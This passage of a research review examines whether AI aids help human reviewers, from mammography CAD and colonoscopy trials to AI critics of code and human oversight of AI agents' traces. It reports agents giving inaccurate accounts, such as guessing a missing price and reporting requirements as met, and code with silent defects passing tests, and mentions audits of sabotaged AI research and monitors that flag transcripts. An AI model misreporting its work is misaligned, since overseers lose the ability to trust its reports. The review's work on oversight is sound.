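If software can match a radiologist, clinics could let it clear the least suspicious examinations on its own, as FocalPoint did with a fifth of cervical slides. Eisemann's team calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the software tagged as normal in PRAIM, the gain in detection would have been almost unchanged, at 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than with double reading.

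AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that a Spanish team ran a partly autonomous AI strategy alongside ordinary double reading for 31,301 women. With the AI strategy, radiologists' workload fell by 64% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by about 15%, more than the researchers had planned to allow. As with CAD, part of the gain in detection may come from a looser threshold for recall.

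### Would the result hold elsewhere?

All these studies compare AI with double reading, the standard in European programmes, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. In MASAI, about 93% of the women in the AI group had only one human reader, and the group still did better than the double-reading group. A single reader without AI should be easier to outperform than two, so at first sight MASAI's result is stronger for American clinics.

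However, American radiologists recall about 9% of women, compared with 2% in MASAI. Because Swedish radiologists recall so few women, they probably leave more visible cancers for software to point out. American radiologists already act on many weaker suspicions, so AI might help them more by reducing false alarms. MASAI can't show how large that benefit would be, because specificity did not change in the trial.

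Caution is also needed because MASAI is a single trial. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the randomised evidence for increased detection comes from one country and one AI system. Across many studies, the average area under the curve for AI alone is about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96. At the lower end, the software would be of little use for triage.

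England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and will use mammograms from 30 sites, according to The Citizen's report of the same title (2026).

A result from December 2026 concerns a different use of AI, again close to rescreening. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI selected women who seemed to be at high risk even though radiologists had passed their mammograms as normal, and some of these women had an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who had the scan. The second check here is MRI, a more sensitive test, so it can find cancers that no reader could see on the mammogram. Because the comparison is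 between selected women with and without MRI, it measures what the scan adds for these women, not how much better AI is at choosing them than age or breast density would be.

### Machine or position?

Several studies have tested one radiologist plus AI against two radiologists, so the studies' results can be compared. In MASAI, a second radiologist also read the 7% of examinations with the highest AI scores.

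| Machine and its position | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| CAD marks (English trial, 2008) | about the same | 15% more |
| AI as an independent reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | 4% more | 4% fewer |
| AI for triage, with marks at the end (MASAI) | 29% more | 8% more |

The number of false alarms was low mostly because the newer AI is better than CAD. CAD marked 82% of the normal cases in the Italian test. A safety net that used it would have been useless because the alert would have appeared after most normal readings. A clinic also could not have used CAD to choose which examinations needed a second radiologist.

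There is also some evidence that new software helps in the role CAD used to have. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, gave two radiologists AI as decision support. According to Hernström's summary, cancer detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, while recalls rose only from 6.2% to 6.6%. It is unclear how reliable that gain of about 40% is, but if it held up, better software alone could explain the newer results. Early studies of CAD were just as promising, and in this study the comparison group came from earlier years, only about 6,000 women had ordinary mammograms with AI, and one of the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

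Where AI is used in the reading process seems to have a large effect on how many more cancers are detected. In ScreenTrustCAD, using the same software on the same women changed the number of cancers detected by between -2% and +8%, depending on its role. With Transpara's algorithm, detection rose 29% in MASAI and 9.5% when it served as a third reader in Germany. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger gain in MASAI might come from showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks as they read. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals of the two results overlap, and the German radiologists already recalled 4.5% of women without AI, more than twice the Swedish rate.

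So the better AI was probably necessary, and where it was placed in the screening process determined how much its ability helped find more cancers. The evidence doesn't show how much of the 29% came from each, because no randomised trial has varied one while keeping the other fixed.

To measure how the software's place in the reading process affects detection, researchers could randomly assign women to groups that use the same software differently. It could mark images from the start, act as a safety net after a normal reading, or read independently, with a consensus meeting. Radiologists would have to be given the same total time for each method. Distinguishing a 29% gain from a 9.5% gain at Swedish detection rates would take about 100,000 women per group, which a trial as large as England's could provide.

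A study could measure the effect of the machine by having CAD and current AI independently read the same examinations, with thresholds set so that both flag equal numbers. Reviewers at a consensus meeting would judge every flag without knowing which system had raised it. Because both systems would read every examination, the study would need far fewer women than one that used a separate group for each system. It would compare how many cancers each system adds to those that radiologists have already found.

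## What happens to reviewers when the AI is wrong, silent or taken away?

An AI aid can make reviewers worse in three ways. They may act on a false alarm, miss a real problem because the AI raised no alarm, or lose some of their own skill and do badly when the AI is unavailable. Relying too much on a machine's alarms or its silence is called automation bias. According to Sánchez, researchers first described it in aviation.

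For rare critical errors, the most serious of these problems is wrongly trusting the AI when it flags nothing, because the reviewer is there to catch what the AI misses. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the AI has found nothing, quickly signs the report as negative, and misses a small mass that the AI also missed.

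### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial, 50 professional mammogram readers judged 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). On average, CAD made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to know how often readers fail when the software has failed, but the trial contained too few such cases, so they assembled 60 more mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the software had marked the cancer correctly on ten, marked only the wrong place on 11, and marked nothing on nine.

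Twenty readers from the trial judged this set of mammograms with the marks. They caught only 52% of the cancers, so the team gave the same set, without marks, to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
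| Normal cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible, so the team excluded six of them after six experienced readers had reviewed the images. Of the remaining cancers that CAD had not marked, readers caught 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

Alberdi's team offered two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed an abnormality and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found some evidence for the second explanation. Volunteers were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass if the software had marked the wrong place, though the same laboratory has not found this in all its experiments.

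Readers with CAD also raised fewer false alarms on the unmarked normal cases. By the simple d′ calculation, a stricter threshold alone would have lowered their sensitivity on unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%. That would account for a little over half of the actual drop, so they also seem to have become worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

The readers had good reason to trust the software when it marked nothing. In each set of the earlier trial it had left only one or two cancers unmarked, and nobody told them it would do much worse on the new set. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five had found its marks more useful.

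People can also fail to notice a weak system in ordinary use. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors see alerts for one patient at a time, so it is hard for them to notice how often the software misses a case.

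The main weakness of Alberdi's comparison is that different people read with and without CAD, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The readers with CAD did somewhat worse even on cancers that CAD marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. That difference could be due to chance, or these readers could have been weaker or stricter from the start.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2006 study by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the results for cancers diagnosed within a year. For cancers the software marked, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For cancers it did not mark, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1% with CAD. The average across all these cancers barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.0%, so it obscured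 this loss. The loss was much smaller than in Alberdi's study, perhaps because Taplin's team had not deliberately chosen cases where the software failed. But two thirds of the women in the set had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original British trial and found gains and losses that had cancelled each other out. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without CAD. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. With CAD, the 44 less able readers' detection rate for easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most able readers' rate for difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval, 3.4 to 25.7).

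The worrying finding that CAD did most harm to the best readers on the hardest cancers is tentative. The researchers chose the cutoff between the two groups of readers after seeing where the effect changed, and only six readers were above it. They also identified the best readers by their scores without CAD. Some of those scores were probably high by luck and would have dropped on a second reading even without CAD. Povyakalo's team thought this drop was unlikely to matter, because a reader's overall ability had little to do with how many cancers they caught.

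### Ten British readers with current AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with a current system from Lunit, which also made the software used in ScreenTrustCAD. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with the AI, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

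On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the normal cases where the AI raised false alarms, however, specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these normal cases, where the AI's marks had scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them much as the absence of a mark would.

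The readers may simply have been stricter about flagging cases in the second round. If they had applied the shift seen on the normal cases to the cancers the AI missed, sensitivity for those cancers would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. It fell to 39%, so strictness probably explains much of the loss but not all of it. Because every reader worked without the AI first, the study can't show whether the AI or the repetition made them stricter.

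The readers' eye movements changed very little. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had caught before, which suggests that they often looked at the cancer and judged it harmless.

The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong. In ScreenTrustCAD, Lunit's software missed fewer than a tenth of the cancers that the screening found, compared with 35% here. The AI's silence should therefore cause harm much less often in a clinic. But the loss on each cancer the AI misses could be larger or smaller than in the test. It could be larger because readers who hardly ever see the AI miss a cancer may trust its silence more.

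Another eye-tracking study found no such harm overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, the system used in the Swedish MASAI trial. They looked longer at the areas around lesions when they had the AI. Hall (2025) reports that sensitivity and specificity did not differ and that the area under the curve was 4% higher with AI. As Taplin's results show, though, average performance can stay the same while readers do worse on the cancers that the software misses.

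### When the losses outweigh the gains

People who design computer aids have to weigh gains for some patients against damage to others, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, point out. For sensitivity, the calculation is short. If the AI flags a share *m* of the cancers, reviewers' sensitivity rises by *g* on those cancers and falls by *l* on the rest, then

net change in sensitivity = *m* × *g* − (1 − *m*) × *l*.

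The result is negative when *m* is smaller than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

Take the 500 cancers among 100,000 women from the first section, of which reviewers find 425 on their own. Suppose the AI flags 400 of the 500, and that reviewers alone would catch 90% of those 400 and 65% of the other 100, which are harder to see. With the AI's help, they catch 95% of the flagged cancers, which is 20 more. The table shows what happens if their sensitivity on the unflagged cancers falls by 7 percentage points, as in Taplin's study, by 20, or by 32, as in the eye-tracking study.

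| Arrangement | Flagged cancers found (of 400) | Unflagged cancers found (of 100) | Total found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 360 | 65 | 425 | 85.0% |
| With AI, loss of 7 points | 380 | 58 | 438 | 87.6% |
| With AI, loss of 20 points | 380 | 45 | 425 | 85.0% |
| With AI, loss of 32 points | 380 | 33 | 413 | 82.6% |

With the largest loss, the AI would have to flag more than 86% of the cancers before it did any good. The loss was smaller in Taplin's study, but the marks helped by only 0.4 points on the marked cancers, so the software would have needed to mark about 95% of all the cancers. The equivalent figure for Kunar's volunteers was about 69%.

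A developer can improve the balance by making the AI flag more cancers. Taib's team recommends this, reasoning that readers can often dismiss false alarms, but warns against showing many more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Readers may also trust a better AI more, which would raise *l* along with *m* and cancel part of the improvement.

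The evidence from real screening is mixed. In MASAI, sensitivity was higher with AI than with double reading, so a net benefit is possible. But in Lehman's study, the radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it.

A net gain in sensitivity can also hide a large loss on one type of cancer. Suppose the AI flags only a tenth of the cancers of a rare type, and reviewers' sensitivity rises by 5 percentage points on those and falls by 20 on the rest. Their sensitivity for that type falls by 17.5 points, but the type may be so rare that their sensitivity across all cancers hardly changes.

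### Following wrong suggestions

Some systems give a verdict on every case, and a wrong verdict can mislead reviewers in either direction. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

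| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

These drops are very large, but they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so the harm compared with reading alone is probably smaller. A wrong category also doesn't always change the woman's care, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same tests. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, in a test where no patient could come to harm. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

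*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a less dramatic result from pathology. Twenty-eight specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgement, was 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

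The harm from wrong AI advice may have little to do with its coming from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Do training and warnings help?

If reviewers rely too much on AI because they don't understand its weaknesses, teaching them about those weaknesses should help. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For half of them, the model's advice contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to Sánchez, these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice.

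The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. But every physician in the trial had taken it, so nobody can tell from the results whether untrained physicians would have done worse, or by how much.

Experiments on volunteers who searched mammograms are a little more encouraging. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling the volunteers about the drawbacks of CAD beforehand made no difference at first. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced their over-reliance, even when cancers were less common. It is unclear how long this effect would last, because a radiologist may hear the warning once and then see the software be right about thousands of normal mammograms.

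Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence scores need to be used carefully, since low scores may have reassured readers in the eye-tracking study.

The kind of output probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Being able to check marks easily also doesn't help when the AI misses a lesion, because without a mark the doctor has no particular place to check.

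### Colonoscopy with and without the AI

Most of what researchers know about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. The important ones are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

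Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised this rate. It was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it in a trial of 685 patients, and 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it in a trial of 1,058. The extra adenomas in the first trial were mainly less than 10 mm across. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues then studied how Polish doctors performed without the software after getting used to it. Four centres had introduced it into routine practice but still did some colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared unaided procedures by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

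The doctors averaged only about 34 unaided procedures each in the later period. At the earlier rate, they would each have found adenomas in about two more patients on average. Such a small difference could reflect a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI, or some other change at the centres, although the drop remained after statistical adjustment. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skills but paid less attention without the AI because they were used to waiting for its marks. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

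Taken at face value, the 6-point loss in unaided work is smaller than the 9 to 14 points the software added in the trials. A centre would gain more than it lost if it used the software in more than roughly 30% to 40% of its procedures. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals, but it suggests the loss matters most where the software is often unavailable.

This is weak evidence about rare targets. Even in the trial with the lower rates, doctors without AI found an adenoma in one patient in five, about 40 times the rate of cancer in breast screening examinations. These doctors get constant practice, and the prevalence effect should be weak. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year sees only about 25 with cancer, and so has far fewer chances to maintain the skill or notice that it has been lost.

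A fall in reviewers' unaided sensitivity would also be hard for anyone else to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 79%, researchers would need about 640 cancers from before AI was introduced and another 640 from afterwards. That means nearly 130,000 mammograms read without AI in each period. A clinic that uses AI for every examination can't make this comparison because it has no unaided readings from the second period.

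## Does AI help people find faults in the work of other AI systems?

A correct mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, but faults in an AI system's writing, code or actions often can't be marked in one place. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, and an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, can misread the task and still take steps that each look sensible. Checking such work can also take much longer than reading a mammogram. German radiologists in the PRAIM study spent a median of 16 to 30 seconds on most mammograms, whereas contractors who reviewed short pieces of code for OpenAI took about 50 minutes on each one. Using AI to do the work saves no time if a reviewer has to redo the work to check it.

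### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI first tried having a language model describe the faults in a text. They asked paid reviewers to list every fault they could find in summaries of long passages. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the flaw they had planted, so the researchers knew which flaw reviewers should find.

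Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The critiques also raised the number of valid faults they listed per summary from 0.62 to 0.96. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the faults listed without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those listed with them, which implies that invalid faults also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Reviewers gained far more valid findings for each additional invalid one than radiologists did with CAD. But all of these summaries contained a flaw, so the comparison can't show how often a critique persuades someone to reject sound work. Reviewers also had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some of the gain may have come from critiques that drew on parts they had skipped.

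OpenAI's next system, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a model of the GPT-4 family in four steps:

1. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
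3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code.
4. The researchers trained one model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

CriticGPT drafted 28 critiques of each piece of code. A search procedure then picked the critique with the highest score, which included a bonus for each passage flagged as faulty. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Raising the bonus is therefore like lowering the threshold at which a radiologist recalls a patient for more tests.

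CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred a model-written critique to a human one 63% of the time. However, a person had already spotted these bugs, so the result is weak evidence about bugs that people overlook.

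Other contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it freely. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. No setting of the length bonus let CriticGPT match these human-AI teams on both counts, so the teams were better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones and had not just changed how readily they reported one.

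The people mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, though. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed probably had a good chance of getting past the team too.

In a test similar to the rescreening of cervical smears, McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the second person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

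These two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, and the 6% is a share of all answers in the unaided check. If CriticGPT flagged a tenth of all answers, for example, reviewers would find problems in 2.4% of the total. That is fewer than the unaided check found, but it would take a tenth of the reviews. CriticGPT would have to flag a quarter of the answers for reviewers to find as many problems. Some of the 24% may also be sound answers that a persuasive critique convinced reviewers were flawed.

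### Do people add anything to a better machine?

CriticGPT was already better than the contractors at finding planted bugs, which raises the question of what a person adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

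People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments that all used the same design, people judged birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

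Results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from fixed options, as reviewers do when they pass or flag a case. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update in which AI agents found and summarised 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of the job, but the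 experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

Neither average is enough to decide whether people should help look for rare failures, because most experiments score overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are dangerous. An AI working alone misses 40 of them and raises 100 false alarms, for a total of 140 mistakes. A reviewer using the AI misses 20 and raises 300 false alarms, for a total of 320. The AI alone is more accurate, at 99.86% against 99.68%, but it misses twice as many dangerous transcripts. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the mistakes made by the reviewer with the AI do a little over half as much harm as those made by the AI alone.

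Vaccaro and colleagues likewise write in their 2024 paper that including people may be worthwhile even when AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. They recommend measures that weight each kind of error by how serious it is.

### Evidence or a verdict

When an AI is better than human reviewers overall, one option is to give people only the cases where the AI is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini models' answers to users. They built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

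The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters, hired online, judged 75.1% correctly, and a majority vote of several raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote reached 71.3%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, with about 72 raters for each and another group without help. Only one significantly improved accuracy, which was to show people the AI's search results and quotations but hide its reasoning and verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

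Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses cancelled out, much as they did for the British mammogram readers with CAD. Showing people two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because the text was so long that they ignored it.

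Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who had the evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the researchers let people from the earlier rounds take part again. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An aid that helps newcomers could therefore make experienced raters less accurate, and those are the people a company would most want looking for dangerous failures.

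When the work is divided by confidence, people never see the sentences on which the AI is confident and wrong. The published figures imply that about 168 of the 1,918 sentences still had the wrong verdict under the best arrangement. Roughly 125 of those were confident AI errors, so better help for the reviewers could not have corrected them. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured its benefit, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

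### Overseeing an agent

A person can check a sentence in a few minutes, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps. Its user sees a trace, which is a running record of what the agent did and why. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce traces faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Displaying them better might help.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies on the display of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people used the existing trace while the agent did tasks such as working out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not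 find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the people noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

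The third study tested a new display built around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
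| Correct answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second and third rows, derived from the published averages, show that people caught no more errors with the new display and that the small rise in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People seemed to find errors faster, but with so few participants that could be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, and the statistical evidence for it is slightly stronger.

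The confidence may have come from the green ticks beside requirements that the agent reported as met. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that it wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A separate model that checked the requirements itself might do better, but the study didn't test one.

Programmers face a similar problem when an agent's code passes its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, a defect made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect that the supplied tests did not catch.

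People readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions. Professionals also seem to overestimate what passing tests show. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

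In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but often the wrong kind, so lack of effort was not the main reason for the misses. One program kept a running total of a customer's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, but rerunning the supplied example could not. People's tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They recognised it in 30 and fixed the defect in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects without such a test. An aid that suggested what to test might therefore help more than one that gave a verdict, but the participants had no separate aid and could only question the agent that had written the code.

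People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so the result could easily be misleading. If the effect is real, one success was enough to make people less watchful. That matters for rare failures because someone reading transcripts may see hundreds of harmless ones in a row.

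### Faults were common in these experiments

The table compares how often faults occurred in the experiments that counted them. It includes Shenoy and colleagues' audit of sabotaged AI research, in which all 25 auditors could use AI tools.

| Experiment | Cases with a fault | Share of faults that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries (Saunders) | All | 27% alone, 45% with critiques |
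| Code with known bugs (McAleese) | All | Higher with CriticGPT than alone |
| Sabotaged research (Shenoy) | About half | 51% with AI tools |
| Agent's answers (Grunde-McLaughlin, third study) | Half | 54% with either display |
| Agent's code (Dissanayake) | Two thirds | 39% of silent defects |

Faults are far rarer in breast screening, and probably in Anthropic's internal transcripts, since its monitors flag so few transcripts. A second contractor rated 6% of the "flawless" answers poorly, and even that rate is 12 times the prevalence of cancer in screening. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts rejecting a true sentence and accepting a false one as equal errors, so their results don't show how many false sentences people caught.

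None of these experiments was designed to test assisted reviewers when faults are rare. They are good evidence that critiques and quoted evidence can help people who already have reason to expect a fault, but they don't show whether the help would last through hundreds of sound cases in a row. It may not, because Kunar's volunteers missed a far larger share of unmarked cancers when cancers were rare.

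Invented faults also become a much bigger burden when dangerous transcripts are rare. Suppose a critic model reports a serious problem in 80% of dangerous transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. If half of the transcripts in a test are dangerous, 94% of its reports are correct, and a reviewer who believes all of them will look excellent. If one transcript in 1,000 is dangerous, only 1.6% of the reports are correct. In a set of 100,000 transcripts, the reviewer would have to reject 4,995 false reports to find 80 true ones.

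Radiologists could dismiss most false CAD marks at a glance, but a false critique comes with an argument, and refuting it may require working through the code or transcript. Checking all 5,075 reports would take more than 4,200 hours if each took 50 minutes, the time OpenAI's contractors spent on each piece of code. Reviewers with less time would have to reject many reports without checking them properly. Radiologists who did this with CAD dismissed most of the correct marks along with the false ones.

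## How do AI developers now search model behaviour for rare safety failures?

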